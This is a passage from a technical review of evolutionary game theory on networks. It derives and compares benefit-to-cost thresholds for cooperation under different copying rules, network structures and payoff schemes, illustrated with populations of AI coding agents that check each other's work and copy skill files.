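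The requirement is stricter in small, dense groups. With 20 agents and eight neighbours each, an agent that counts its own score must sample at least five neighbours before any benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. The required benefit-to-cost ratio is 421 when it samples five neighbours and still 91 when it samples all eight.

Agents may also differ in how many neighbours they sample. Wang and colleagues simulated 100 agents with five neighbours each and kept the average sample at three. If agents ignored their own scores, it made no difference whether all of them sampled three or the number varied from one to five. If they counted their own scores, variation made cooperation harder, because sampling fewer neighbours raises the benefit-to-cost threshold more than sampling extra neighbours lowers it. With five neighbours, the formula gives a threshold of 9 when every agent samples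 three, 13 when every agent samples two, and about 7.7 when every agent samples four.

An agent may also give its own score more weight than a neighbour's. If each agent looks at all k of its neighbours and counts its own score as much as r of theirs, the formula gives a threshold of k + 2r in a large population. For example, if each agent has four neighbours and gives its own score half the total weight, r is 4 and the threshold is 12.

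A copying rule that is sensible for one agent can hinder cooperation in the group. The operator of a single agent would want it to consider its own results before changing its prompt, since otherwise it will sometimes discard a good one. But a defector's good results come partly from the cooperators next to it, and when it compares scores, those results make it less likely to change. Wang and colleagues liken this resistance to status quo bias, people's tendency to stay with what they already do.

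They also find an exception in public goods games, where each group of neighbours pays into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. In these games, counting one's own score can help cooperation if the network has few triangles. But by their formula, this can happen only in populations of fewer than (k² + k + 2)/2 agents, where k is the number of neighbours each agent has. With four neighbours each, the limit is fewer than 11 agents. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026), which studies imitation in populations made up of overlapping groups, also finds that adding an agent's own strategy to the ones it considers makes cooperation harder.

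### Copying from agents other than one's neighbours

So far, agents have copied only from the agents whose work they might check. Ohtsuki, Nowak and Pacheco (2007), in *Breaking the symmetry between interaction and replacement in evolutionary dynamics on graphs*, separate the two relationships. Each agent has h neighbours on an interaction network, where it plays the game, and g neighbours on a copying network, where it competes to pass on its strategy. Of these links, l appear in both networks. For death-birth updating, weak selection and a large population, selection favours cooperation if

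b/c > hg/l

Copies start out next to their source on the copying network, so cooperators cluster on that network. But cooperators help their neighbors on the interaction network, so a cooperator gets extra help from its relatives only through links that are in both networks.

The formula also follows from a two-step random walk that starts at any agent and takes one random step on the copying network, then one on the interaction network. The walk returns to its start if the first step follows a link that both networks share, which has probability l/g, and the second step goes back along that link, which has probability 1/h. The chance of returning is therefore l/(gh). Allen and Nowak's condition for large populations is that b times this chance exceeds c. When the two networks are identical, the chance is 1/k and the condition reduces to the original rule.

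Suppose each coding agent exchanges checks with four others and can copy from four others. If these are the same four, then h = g = l = 4 and the threshold is 16/4 = 4. If only two are the same, then l = 2 and the threshold is 16/2 = 8. If only one is the same, the threshold is 16, and if none are, no benefit is large enough. Giving agents new review partners while they keep copying from their old ones could therefore double the required benefit without changing how many links any agent has.

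If one network contains the other, the threshold is the number of links each agent has in the larger one. The threshold is therefore 8 for an agent that exchanges checks with four others and can copy from those four and four more, and also for one that exchanges checks with eight and can copy from four of them. Under imitation updating, the condition is b/c > h(g + 2)/l, where h is the number of interaction links per agent, g is the number of copying links, and l is the number of links that are both. The threshold then rises to 10 with the extra copying links and 12 with the extra interaction links.

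Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the death-birth formula on random networks of 100 and 500 agents, with w = 0.1. For each combination of h, g and l, they generated 3,000 pairs of networks and ran 5,000 simulations on each pair. Swapping h and g made no difference, as the formula predicts. Cooperators needed a somewhat higher benefit-to-cost ratio than predicted, especially in the smaller population. With h = g = 6 and l = 2, the formula gives a ratio of 18, while the shift they report implies about 27 for 100 agents and about 19 for 500.

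Birth-death updating and pairwise comparison never favour cooperation, and Allen and Nowak prove that this holds even when agents compete with neighbours on one network and help neighbours on another. A common explanation is that cooperators compete with the agents they help, which cancels the gain from clustering. Allen and Nowak call this explanation "incomplete", and it doesn't cover the case where the two networks differ. A better explanation is that a cooperator's neighbours on the copying network receive at least as much help as the cooperator itself does, whether or not the cooperator helps them.

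### Leaderboards and shared prompt libraries

A leaderboard lets agents copy from anyone in the population. For 100 agents that each exchange checks with four others, g = 99 and h = l = 4. The threshold formula hg/l doesn't apply here, because it assumes a population much larger than g. Using it anyway would give a threshold of 99.

Allen and Nowak's condition for finite populations does apply to highly symmetrical interaction networks. For this leaderboard it is approximately

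−98c − 0.99b > 0

so no benefit is large enough. Because its copies are scattered across the population, a cooperator pays for four checks and gets no extra help in return. The interaction network still determines who checks whose work, but cooperators no longer gain anything from it.

If agents can copy from their four interaction neighbours and some others, and the networks are symmetrical enough, the same condition gives a benefit-to-cost threshold of 9.3 when each agent can copy from eight agents, 33 for 20 agents and 196 for 40. Cooperation becomes impossible when each agent can copy from 50, which is half the population.

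A shared prompt library acts like a leaderboard if every agent can draw on every prompt. Showing each agent a short random selection would not help, because the prompts would still come from the whole population. Showing each agent only the prompts of the agents it exchanges checks with would restore the threshold of about k. In the simulated market where bankrupt agents' replacements received instructions based on those of the top earners, scores determined who left and copying could reach across the whole population, both of which work against cooperation.

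Cooperation is still possible when agents use a library only occasionally and otherwise copy the agents they work with, because the threshold then rises much less. Suppose agents spread a fraction m of their copying weight over everyone else and give the rest to their interaction neighbours. In a large population, the random walk then returns to its start with probability (1 − m)/k, and the threshold is k/(1 − m). With four neighbours, the threshold rises from 4 to 4.4 if a tenth of the weight goes to the library and to 8 if half does.

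### Agents that follow different rules

A real population might mix agents that rely heavily on their own results with others that readily follow their neighbours. *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation* (Wang, 2026) lets agents differ in the weight θ they give their own results and in how many neighbours they sample. When all agents had the same number of neighbours, varying θ between agents did not affect whether selection favoured cooperation. On networks with a few highly connected agents, cooperation generally became easier if those agents relied more on their own results than others did. When the average θ was low, however, it became slightly easier if they relied less on their own results than others did.

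How often each agent updates can also affect cooperation. Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly heterogeneous networks facilitate the emergence of collective cooperation*, found that uneven networks favour cooperation more than even ones do if agents with more links update less often. An operator could arrange this by replacing well-connected agents less often.

Wang also looked for the pattern among people, using a network of 464,853 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and jointly writing software. Wang measured cooperation by developers' work on other people's projects on one day in February 2025. Average cooperation among the neighbours of highly connected developers was 0.327 when the highly connected developer scored low on both firmness and attention to neighbours, and 0.544 when that developer scored high on both. In regressions that compared similar developers, only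 firmness remained a reliable predictor. The data are consistent with the model but don't test its mechanism, because they don't show anyone copying a neighbour's strategy. The firmness measure is also partly based on how often a developer rejects outsiders' contributions, which only indirectly measures reluctance to copy.

Agents could also copy at the level of teams. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (2025) studies public goods games in overlapping groups and finds that cooperation does well if an agent picks an outstanding group and then copies a random member of it. This is plausible because groups with many cooperators earn more, but the top earner within a group is likely to be a defector. An operator who copies a random agent from the best team is less likely to select that defector than one who copies the team's top earner.

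The largest effect in Wang's model appears when cooperators and defectors differ in how much weight they give their own strategy. If cooperators give theirs more weight, selection favours them and the benefit-to-cost ratio hardly matters, because under weak selection even a modest difference in weight has a larger effect than payoffs do.

To see the size of the effect without payoffs, suppose 100 agents have the same number of neighbours each. An updating cooperator keeps its strategy 50% of the time, and an updating defector does so 40% of the time. Across any link between the two, the defector is 1.2 times as likely to copy the cooperator as the cooperator is to copy the defector. A lone cooperator then takes over with probability (1 − 1/1.2)/(1 − 1/1.2¹⁰⁰), or about 16.7%, compared with 1.34% in the earlier example of death-birth updating.

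A skill file with instructions to check neighbours' work and keep the file could therefore spread even if b/c is below k. A file with instructions to skip the checks and keep the file would have the same advantage. If defectors keep their strategy 50% of the time and cooperators 40%, a lone cooperator's chance of taking over falls to about two in a billion.

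## Exact copying instead of noisy copying

The thresholds k and k + 2 assume noisy copying, so they may not hold for agents that always adopt the best-scoring skill file they see. For such agents on a ring, comparing a few payoffs shows that cooperators and defectors can persist side by side if b/c is above 2.

### Selection intensity

Theorists often describe how closely copying follows success with the Fermi function, which comes from statistical physics. Agent i, with payoff Pi, compares itself with a random neighbour j, with payoff Pj, and takes j's strategy with probability

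1/(1 + exp(−β(Pj − Pi)))

This is a form of pairwise comparison, and β is the intensity of selection. At β = 0, the agent copies its neighbour half the time, whatever their scores. As β grows, the agent comes closer to always copying a neighbour with a higher score and never copying one with a lower score. The table gives the chance of copying a neighbour whose score differs by 4 points, as in the earlier example, where a cooperator has 6 points and a defector has 10.

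| β | Neighbour is 4 points ahead | Neighbour is 4 points behind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 10 | almost 100% | about 4 in a billion billion |

A value of β means little without the units of the payoffs. Measuring compute in units a hundred times smaller makes every payoff a hundred times larger, which has the same effect as multiplying β by 100.

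The fitness formula 1 − w + wP can't produce exact copying, even at w = 1. For death-birth and imitation updating, theorists can instead use a fitness of exp(βP), as Wang and colleagues do. When β is small, this is close to 1 + βP, so the weak-selection thresholds stay the same.

Both strategies can last forever under exact copying, but if β is finite, a worse strategy always has some chance of being copied. Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary game dynamics in a growing structured population*, point out that one strategy must therefore die out eventually once the population stops growing, although this can take a very long time.

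### Copying the best neighbour on a ring

Suppose every agent on a ring simultaneously adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its two neighbours. At the end of a long block of cooperators, C2, C1, D1 and D2 again score 2b − 2c, b − 2c, b and 0.

D1 compares its score with those of C1 and D2. D1's score is the highest, so it keeps defecting at every benefit-to-cost ratio. The same is true of any defector next to a cooperator on the ring, because the defector gets at least b and the cooperator gets at most b − 2c, so cooperators never replace defectors.

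C1 compares itself with C2 and D1. It keeps cooperating if C2 scores more than D1, which requires 2b − 2c > b, or b/c > 2. If b/c is below 2, C1 copies D1 and defection spreads.

For example, if a check costs 1 and saves 3, C2 scores 4, C1 scores 1 and D1 scores 3. C1 scores less than the defector beside it, but C2 scores more than both, so C1 copies C2 and stays a cooperator. If a check saves only 1.5, C2 scores 1 and D1 scores 1.5, so C1 copies D1 and defects.

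A lone defector among cooperators scores 2b because both its neighbours help it. No cooperator can score more than 2b − 2c, so both neighbours copy the defector, whatever the value of b/c. The defectors now form a block of three, in which the middle one scores 0 and those at the ends score b. The cooperators next to the block face the same comparison as C1, so the block stops growing if b/c > 2. If b/c is below 2, the block gains two agents per round, and a ring of 100 agents reaches full defection after 50 rounds.

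Cooperators also need other cooperators nearby to survive. One or two cooperators among defectors disappear even when b/c is very high, because they have no neighbour that scores 2b − 2c. Three in a row survive if b/c > 2 and the defectors on each side are in blocks of at least two. If half the agents on a large ring start as cooperators, in random positions, about 14% end up cooperating. If 90% start as cooperators, about 72% do. Raising b/c from 3 to 100 doesn't change either result.

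### The noisy threshold of 4

Noisy imitation on a ring, which also counts the agent's own score, has a threshold of 4. At that point, the boundary between cooperators and defectors changes the direction in which it tends to move. The threshold of 2 for exact copying is different because cooperators stop retreating there but don't start to advance.

Exponential fitness shows how one result turns into the other. If D1 updates under imitation updating, it switches to cooperation with probability

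1/(1 + exp(2βc) + exp(−β(b − 2c)))

and if C1 updates, it switches to defection with probability

1/(1 + exp(β(b − 2c)) + exp(−2βc))

These are equal when b = 4c for any β above 0, so the threshold stays at 4 under stronger selection rather than gradually falling to 2. If b/c is above 2, the boundary moves less and less as β becomes large. The table gives the chances for c = 1.

| β | b/c = 3: D1 switches | b/c = 3: C1 switches | b/c = 5: D1 switches | b/c = 5: C1 switches |
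|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 33.22% | 33.44% | 33.44% | 33.22% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 25.9% | 11.8% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 485 million | 1 in 10 trillion |
| exact copying | never | never | never | never |

At a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3, cooperators decline much faster at β = 1 than at either 0.01 or 10. They still tend to decline at β = 10, but if each agent updates once a day, C1 switches only about once in 60 years, so an operator would see two stable groups. At a ratio of 5, noisy imitation lets cooperators spread, while nearly exact imitation keeps them where they are. Exact copying therefore largely preserves the number of cooperators, whether noisy copying would reduce or increase it.

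### Seeing one neighbour or two

Exact copying alone does not protect cooperators on a ring. If each agent compares itself with only one random neighbour, as in the Fermi function with a very large β, C1 will eventually compare itself with D1. C1 scores b − 2c and D1 scores b, so C1 defects. D1 never switches to cooperation, so defectors advance at every benefit-to-cost ratio. C1 survives under the best-neighbour rule only because it sees C2 and D1 at the same time.

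Leaving out the agent's own score has the opposite effect. Altrock, Traulsen and Nowak (2017), in *Evolutionary games on cycles with strong selection*, solved death-birth updating on the ring with exponential fitness as β goes to infinity. A random agent disappears, and its higher-scoring neighbour always fills the place. Applied to the donation game, their formulas again give a boundary threshold of 2, but now cooperators advance when b/c is above 2. Three neighbouring cooperators in a ring of defectors then spread until only two defectors are left. These two survive because each gets b from the cooperator beside it, which is enough to win the other's place when the other disappears.

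In the same model, a lone defector among cooperators disappears a third of the time, since it is as likely to be removed as either of its neighbours. Otherwise it becomes a pair, which cannot grow if b/c > 2 and takes over if b/c < 2. Chance still matters under exact copying because the removals are random. Altrock and colleagues simulated a ring of ten with a benefit of 8 and a cost of 5, a ratio of 1.6. When defectors took over, they needed an average of 48.4 steps, with a standard deviation of 15.5. Without selection, the average would be 165.

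The usual test for whether selection favours cooperation, which compares a lone cooperator's fixation probability with 1/N, is misleading in this model. A lone cooperator scores −2c and loses every contest against a defector, so its fixation probability is 0 at any benefit-to-cost ratio. If b/c > 2, a lone defector's fixation probability is also 0. By this test, selection then opposes both strategies, even though a group of three cooperators would convert almost the whole ring.

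The result for birth-death updating changes even more. Under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours cooperation, but in the limit of strong selection, a population of cooperators on a ring resists takeover if b/c > 2. Above that ratio, the highest scorers are cooperators whose neighbours all cooperate, so their copies replace only other cooperators.

### Two-dimensional lattices

In the best-known study of exact copying, Nowak and May (1992) put cooperators and defectors on a square grid. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) gives a runnable version. Each agent plays with its eight neighbours and with itself. All agents then update at the same time, each copying the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. An agent playing a cooperator gets 1 if it cooperates and 1.85 if it defects, and an agent playing a defector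 gets 0.

If everyone met everyone, defectors would win this game. On the grid, clusters of both types grow, collide and break up, and the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318 from most starting points. A single defector in the middle of a grid of cooperators produces a symmetrical, ever-changing pattern.

Nowak and May's game is easier on cooperators than the donation game, because a cooperator loses nothing when a defector exploits it. In a donation game with the same rewards of 1 for mutual cooperation and 1.85 for exploiting a cooperator, the exploited cooperator would get −0.85 and b/c would be about 2.2.

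For the donation game itself, a straight boundary gives a simple comparison. With eight neighbours and no play against oneself, a cooperator on the boundary has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b − 8c. The cooperator behind it scores 8b − 8c, and the defector opposite scores 3b. With four neighbours, the three scores are 3b − 4c, 4b − 4c and b. The best-neighbour rule then gives these ranges:

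| Neighbours | Cooperators retreat | Boundary stays still | Cooperators advance | Noisy imitation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | b/c below 1.33 | 1.33 to 2 | above 2 | 6 |
| 8 | b/c below 1.6 | 1.6 to 4 | above 4 | 10 |

Cooperators on a straight boundary can advance, unlike those on the ring, because other cooperators along the boundary help them. They can do so at benefit-to-cost ratios well below the threshold for noisy copying. But few boundaries are straight in practice. A lone defector scores kb, more than any cooperator can, so it always converts its neighbours. A defector at a corner may also have enough cooperating neighbours to advance.

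Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, tested how much these results depend on the copying rule. They simulated a wide range of two-strategy games on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours and on random networks with the same numbers of links. In the prisoner's dilemma, lattices clearly helped cooperation only when agents copied their best neighbour. The benefit almost vanished under the other rules they tested. Under one of these, each agent looks at one random neighbour and, if that neighbour scored higher, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference in score. Never copying a lower-scoring neighbour is therefore not enough to produce Nowak and May's result.

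Roca and colleagues also found that triangles of linked agents affect cooperation under best-neighbour copying. A lattice with four neighbours per agent has no triangles and gave much the same results as a random network. Lattices with six or eight neighbours have many triangles, and cooperation did much better on them than on random networks. Triangles don't affect the weak-selection threshold, but an operator whose agents copy exactly would need to know how the links are arranged as well as how many each agent has.

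### Updating together or one at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected that Nowak and May's patterns depended on all agents updating at once. They repeated the simulation on a 99 × 99 grid with one defector in the centre. With simultaneous updates, they got the same pattern as Nowak and May. When they let one agent at a time adopt its best neighbour's strategy, every agent was defecting within about a hundred generations. They argued that people and animals seldom act simultaneously, so simulations of them should not assume that they do.

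Other changes can also reduce or eliminate cooperation in this game. In *Robustness and fragility*, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) made agents pick a strategy at random in a small fraction of updates. When 4% of choices were random, the share of cooperators fell from about 32% to 15%. At 5%, it fell to 3%, and nearly all of those cooperators came from the random choices. Cooperation also failed to emerge when agents didn't play against themselves, or when two defectors got 0.1 each instead of 0. But when agents got 1.3 instead of 1.85 for exploiting a cooperator, more than half of them cooperated in the long run, even with one-at-a-time updates and all the other changes combined.

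Huberman and Glance's result holds for the game they ran, but not for most others. Roca and colleagues compared the two kinds of timing across their range of games and found broadly similar results for best-neighbour copying. The main exceptions were games with a strong temptation to defect and little or no penalty for being exploited, including Nowak and May's. Donation games are outside that region, because an exploited cooperator loses c. On the ring, the threshold is 2 with either kind of timing. The only difference is that a lone defector's block stops at two agents instead of three when agents update one at a time, because the second defector halves the first one's score before the other neighbour updates.

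AI agents can update all at once or at different times. Nowak and May's timing applies if an operator has every agent compare the same day's scores and replace its skill file in one nightly release. If each agent revises its file when it finishes a task, Huberman and Glance's timing applies. A staggered release is probably closer to Huberman and Glance's timing, at least in the original game, where Izquierdo and colleagues report that having about 15% of agents out of step is enough to eliminate cooperation.

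Agents may also update at different times but rely on old scores, for example from a leaderboard that refreshes once a week. Huberman and Glance simulated such delays and found that longer ones led to more cooperation. But synchronised releases don't always help cooperators. Under noisy copying on a ring, they remove the advantage cooperators get from the network.

### The prospects for a general formula

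The ring and the straight boundary are easy to analyse because only a few arrangements of neighbours can occur. On an arbitrary network, even predicting whether a strategy can take over may be impractical. Ibsen-Jensen, Chatterjee and Nowak (2016), in *The computational complexity of ecological and evolutionary spatial dynamics*, studied birth-death updating without assuming weak selection. They asked whether a single mutant in a random position has any chance of taking over, and roughly how large that chance is.

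The answers depend on how payoffs affect copying. If fitness equals the payoff, with negative payoffs counted as zero, both questions are PSPACE-complete when agents may copy along different links from the ones they play on. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, though possibly only in an impractical amount of time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method exists for solving them. If fitness is an exponential function of the payoff, the first question is easy because a mutant has some chance on every connected network, but estimating that chance to within a given error is still PSPACE-complete.

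The proof uses networks that simulate a computer program. Four agents represent each true-or-false variable, and one agent represents each instruction of the form "if these conditions hold, change that variable". A mutant can take over only if the program eventually makes a particular variable true. A simple formula for fixation probabilities on every network would therefore predict the outcome of any such program, so such a formula is very unlikely to exist.

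The problem doesn't arise under weak selection, which requires only averages from copying that ignores payoffs. A computer can find these by solving a set of linear equations. Special cases can still have formulas despite the hardness results. Ibsen-Jensen and colleagues show that fixation probabilities are easy to compute when everyone meets everyone, and the ring has exact solutions too. Their constructions for payoff-based fitness use games unlike the donation game, so they don't rule out a simpler answer for that game.

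Some recent results give limits instead of exact thresholds. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) studies networks in which some links count for more than others. It proves that if agents average their payoffs over their links and copy along the same links, selection can't favour cooperation when b is no larger than c, at any selection strength its model allows. This limit on b/c is far below k, and the proof doesn't carry over directly to payoffs summed over all links. For summed payoffs on growing networks, the evidence comes mainly from simulations. In the simulations in *Cooperation and its evolution in growing systems with cultural reproduction* (Gomez Portillo, 2012), the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs falls as β rises.

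## Networks where some agents have many more links than others

The thresholds k and k + 2 come from networks where every agent has the same number of neighbours. In a group of AI agents, a lead agent may instead exchange work with dozens of others, each of which deals only with the lead. For uneven networks, Ohtsuki and colleagues replaced k with the mean number of neighbours because it roughly fitted their simulations. The mean is a poor guide when agents differ a lot in how many neighbours they have, because the threshold then depends on how the links are arranged and on whether an agent's score is a sum or an average over its links.

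### The mean degree of neighbours

The agents that compete for an empty place are all neighbours of the agent that left, and neighbours tend to have more links than the average agent. An agent with 50 links is a neighbour of 50 others, while an agent with one link is a neighbour of only one. Konno (2010), in *A Condition for Cooperation in a Game on Complex Networks*, therefore replaced the mean degree with the mean degree of neighbours. If the degrees of linked agents are uncorrelated, the condition is

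b/c > ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the mean of the squared degrees. The right side equals the mean degree plus the variance of the degrees divided by their mean, so unevenness always raises the threshold.

The derivation changes the pair approximation only by giving every competitor the mean degree of neighbours. A cooperator still has one more cooperating neighbour than a defector, but it bears the cost of helping more agents.

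With a mean degree of 10, the threshold is 10 if all agents have the same degree and 11 if links are placed at random. The threshold can be much higher in a scale-free network, where a few agents have very many links. In the most uneven of these networks, the mean degree of neighbours keeps rising as the network grows, even though the mean degree hardly changes. Konno concludes that cooperation is impossible in such networks in the limit of infinite size.

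Konno's simulations of 600 to 700 agents agreed well with the condition, and random networks favoured cooperation more than scale-free ones with the same mean degree. But the scale-free networks were only mildly uneven, so the simulations didn't test the condition on highly uneven networks, where it differs most from the original rule.

The two numbers differ for ten coding agents split into two teams, each with a lead and four members. Members exchange checks only with their lead, and the two leads also exchange checks with each other, so a lead has five links and a member has one. The mean degree is (2 × 5 + 8 × 1)/10 = 1.8. The mean squared degree is (2 × 25 + 8 × 1)/10 = 5.8, so Konno's condition gives a threshold of 5.8/1.8 = 3.22. A check that saves twice its cost would meet the original rule's threshold of 1.8 but not Konno's.

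Konno's condition is only a rough guide here, because it assumes uncorrelated degrees and these members link only to leads.

### The exact threshold

The condition that Allen and colleagues derived from the meeting times of traces, known as coalescence times, also holds on uneven networks. If t₃ is larger than t₁, it gives the threshold

(b/c)* = t₂/(t₃ − t₁)

As before, tₙ is the average meeting time for two agents n random steps apart. On an uneven network, the first agent must be drawn with probability proportional to its number of links, because an agent with more links competes for more empty places. In the two-team network without payoffs, a new strategy has a 28% chance of taking over if it starts with a team lead and a 5.6% chance if it starts with a team member.

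In this network, the traces from a member and its lead take 3.46 steps to meet on average, and those from the two leads take 9.98. The network has eight links between a member and its lead and one between the two leads, so t₁, the average over all nine, is 4.186. The same method gives t₂ = 3.186 and t₃ = 5.274. The threshold is 3.186/(5.274 − 4.186) = 2.93, which is well above the mean degree and slightly below Konno's value.

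The exact threshold can also be far from both the mean degree and the mean degree of neighbours. Suppose a lead agent exchanges checks with 100 other agents, and those 100 also exchange checks with each other in 50 pairs. The mean degree is 2.97 and the mean degree of neighbours is 34.7, but the exact threshold is 8.35.

If the 100 agents are linked only to their lead, in a network called a star, no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. When a member leaves, the lead, its only neighbour, fills the place without a contest. When the lead leaves, the members compete for its place, and all of them have received the same help from it. A cooperating member has also given up c, so it always does worse than one that doesn't cooperate. In the formula, t₃ equals t₁, because one random step and three random steps both end at a random member if they start from the lead, and at the lead if they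 start from a member.

Linking the leads of two stars makes cooperation possible. When one lead leaves, the other now competes to fill its place, and its own team has been helping it. With many members in each team, the benefit-to-cost threshold is close to 2.5.

Allen and colleagues also calculated thresholds for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents. In 29% of them, no benefit was large enough for selection to favour cooperation. In the others, the threshold was always above the mean degree. The mean degree of neighbours approximated the threshold reasonably well for many networks, but thresholds varied considerably among networks with the same value. The agents' degrees alone do not determine the threshold, since some networks of six agents have the same list of degrees but different thresholds.

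Links can also differ in strength. Suppose every agent has four neighbours, but deals with and copies one of them five times as readily as each of the others. If these partnerships are mutual, the threshold in a large population falls from 4 to about 2.3. An operator could therefore make cooperation easier by giving agents regular partners, without removing any links.

### Thresholds and the size of the effect

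A network with a lower threshold doesn't always help cooperation more. *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) shows this with two uneven networks of 50 agents, and the two-team network is another example. With 49 members in each team, it has 100 agents and a threshold of 2.54, compared with 3.13 for a network of 100 agents with three neighbours each. But if a check saves five times its cost and w = 0.01, Allen and colleagues' formula gives a lone cooperator a 1.02% chance of taking over the two-team network and a 1.29% chance of taking over the other. Chance has more influence in the two-team network because the two leads' strategies largely determine the outcome, so payoffs have little time to affect it.

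Two 2026 papers extend the coalescence method. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* gives a threshold for any starting arrangement of cooperators, based on how long pairs of agents are expected to cooperate at the same time. An operator who chooses where to place cooperators could use this threshold. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* covers games that change as agents play them, which requires meeting times for sets of three traces as well as pairs. Both papers calculate the threshold from random walks on a fixed network, so neither result covers a network that newcomers keep joining.

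### Accumulated and averaged payoffs

Allen and colleagues' main formula uses averaged payoffs, which divide an agent's total score by its number of links. Konno uses accumulated payoffs, which add up the results from all links, as do Ohtsuki and colleagues. If every agent has the same number of links, averaging only makes selection weaker, so the weak-selection threshold stays the same. If some agents have more links than others, averaging can change which strategy wins.

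Suppose a cooperating lead has 20 neighbours, 12 of which cooperate, and a check costs 1 and saves 5. The lead's accumulated payoff is 12 × 5 − 20 = 40, and its average payoff per neighbour is 40 / 20 = 2. A defecting member whose only neighbour is this lead scores 5 either way. The lead therefore scores much higher than the member if payoffs are accumulated, but lower if they are averaged.

Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2013), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, note that when payoffs are accumulated, all agents play the same game, but hubs play it more often. When payoffs are averaged, agents with different numbers of links are in effect playing different games. For a cooperating hub with 20 links, for example, the effective cost of helping each neighbour is only c/20.

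Allen and colleagues also give a formula for accumulated payoffs. The table compares exact thresholds with the two approximations.

| Network | Mean degree | Mean degree of neighbours (Konno) | Exact threshold, averaged | Exact threshold, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, 10 agents | 1.80 | 3.22 | 2.93 | 2.30 |
| Two teams, 100 agents | 1.98 | 25.7 | 2.54 | 1.14 |
| One lead and 50 pairs | 2.97 | 34.7 | 8.35 | 4.34 |
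| One lead and 100 members (star) | 1.98 | 50.5 | none | none |

Accumulating payoffs lowers the threshold on every network in the table where cooperation is possible. In the larger two-team network, the threshold is just above 1, because a lead with a cooperating team can score far more than any member can. Konno's condition leaves out this advantage because it treats all competitors as having the same degree. In the star, the lead never has to compete for a place, so its high score doesn't help.

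### Hubs under stronger selection

Konno's conclusion that scale-free networks suppress cooperation contradicts an influential earlier result. In 2005, Santos and Pacheco simulated the prisoner's dilemma and a related game on scale-free networks. According to *Does the scale-free topology favor the emergence of cooperation?*, they found that cooperation became dominant across the whole range of payoffs they tried. The same paper repeats the prisoner's dilemma on such networks and finds that the results depend strongly on how agents update their strategies.

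*Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations* (Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts, 2006) extended the result to a third game. With accumulated payoffs and populations of 10,000 agents, cooperation generally increased as links became more unevenly distributed, and was highest when hubs were linked to one another. Being exploited was a bigger obstacle to cooperation than the temptation to exploit others. This matters for the donation game because an exploited cooperator loses c.

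Hubs have high scores, so their neighbours copy them. If a hub cooperates, its neighbours start to cooperate too, which raises its score further. A hub that defects eventually has nobody left to exploit, because its neighbours start to defect as well. A cooperating hub can then outscore it, and the defecting hub copies it and starts to cooperate. In one simulation in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks* (Szolnoki, Perc and Danku, 2007), the last defecting hub switched after about 16,000 rounds of updating, and the defectors around it soon followed.

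Besides the network, these simulations differ from Konno's model in that they start with many cooperators instead of one, selection is not weak, and each agent compares itself with one random neighbour. This last rule, pairwise comparison, never favours cooperation under weak selection when all agents have the same number of links, so the success of cooperators here depends on the hubs and on payoffs strong enough to make others copy them.

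Szolnoki and colleagues tested how much of this success comes from accumulating payoffs. Their agents had four links on average and received 1 for mutual cooperation, between 1 and 2 for exploiting a cooperator, and nothing otherwise. With accumulated payoffs, cooperators dominated throughout this range. Cooperation declined steadily as the researchers shifted the score from the accumulated payoff towards the average. With fully averaged payoffs, cooperators nearly died out once the payoff for exploiting a cooperator exceeded 1.2, much as they do on regular networks.

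The decline happened because cooperators lost hubs to defectors more and more often, and so couldn't spread cooperation to their neighbours. Cooperators still held most of the hubs until payoffs were almost fully averaged, so the decline wasn't due to defectors occupying them. Strategies didn't start to spread mainly from agents with few links to agents with many until averaging was complete.

A charge for each link has a similar effect. Masuda, in *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, simulated 5,000 agents with eight links on average, half of them cooperators at the start. Every agent paid h for each of its links, whether it cooperated or defected, and mutual cooperation earned 1 before this charge. The charge made no difference when all agents had eight links. On scale-free networks, it had three effects, depending on its size:

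- Below about 0.24, hubs still scored well and spread cooperation.
- From 0.24 to about 2, hubs scored less than agents with few links, and their advantage for cooperation shrank. It was gone by the time the charge reached 1.
- Above about 2, agents with few links lost the least and kept their initial strategies for a very long time. About half the population was still cooperating after 5,000 rounds, but only because change was so slow.

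Masuda got qualitatively the same results for the donation game. Hubs can therefore promote cooperation, but only if agents with more links reliably score higher.

Adding links may not help cooperation. *Building Cooperative Networks* (Gomez Portillo, 2012) found that on fixed scale-free networks with accumulated payoffs, the benefit-to-cost ratio required for cooperation rises with the average number of links per agent. The paper noted that an earlier study had reported the opposite.

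### Payoffs for agents with limited compute

For AI agents, the relevant payoff is the score that determines which agents others copy. If an operator copies the skill file of the agent with the largest total savings, payoffs accumulate. If the operator ranks agents by savings per task, payoffs are closer to averages. *Public goods games on any population structure* (2024) derives results for both and describes accumulated payoffs as the more intuitive choice for real systems.

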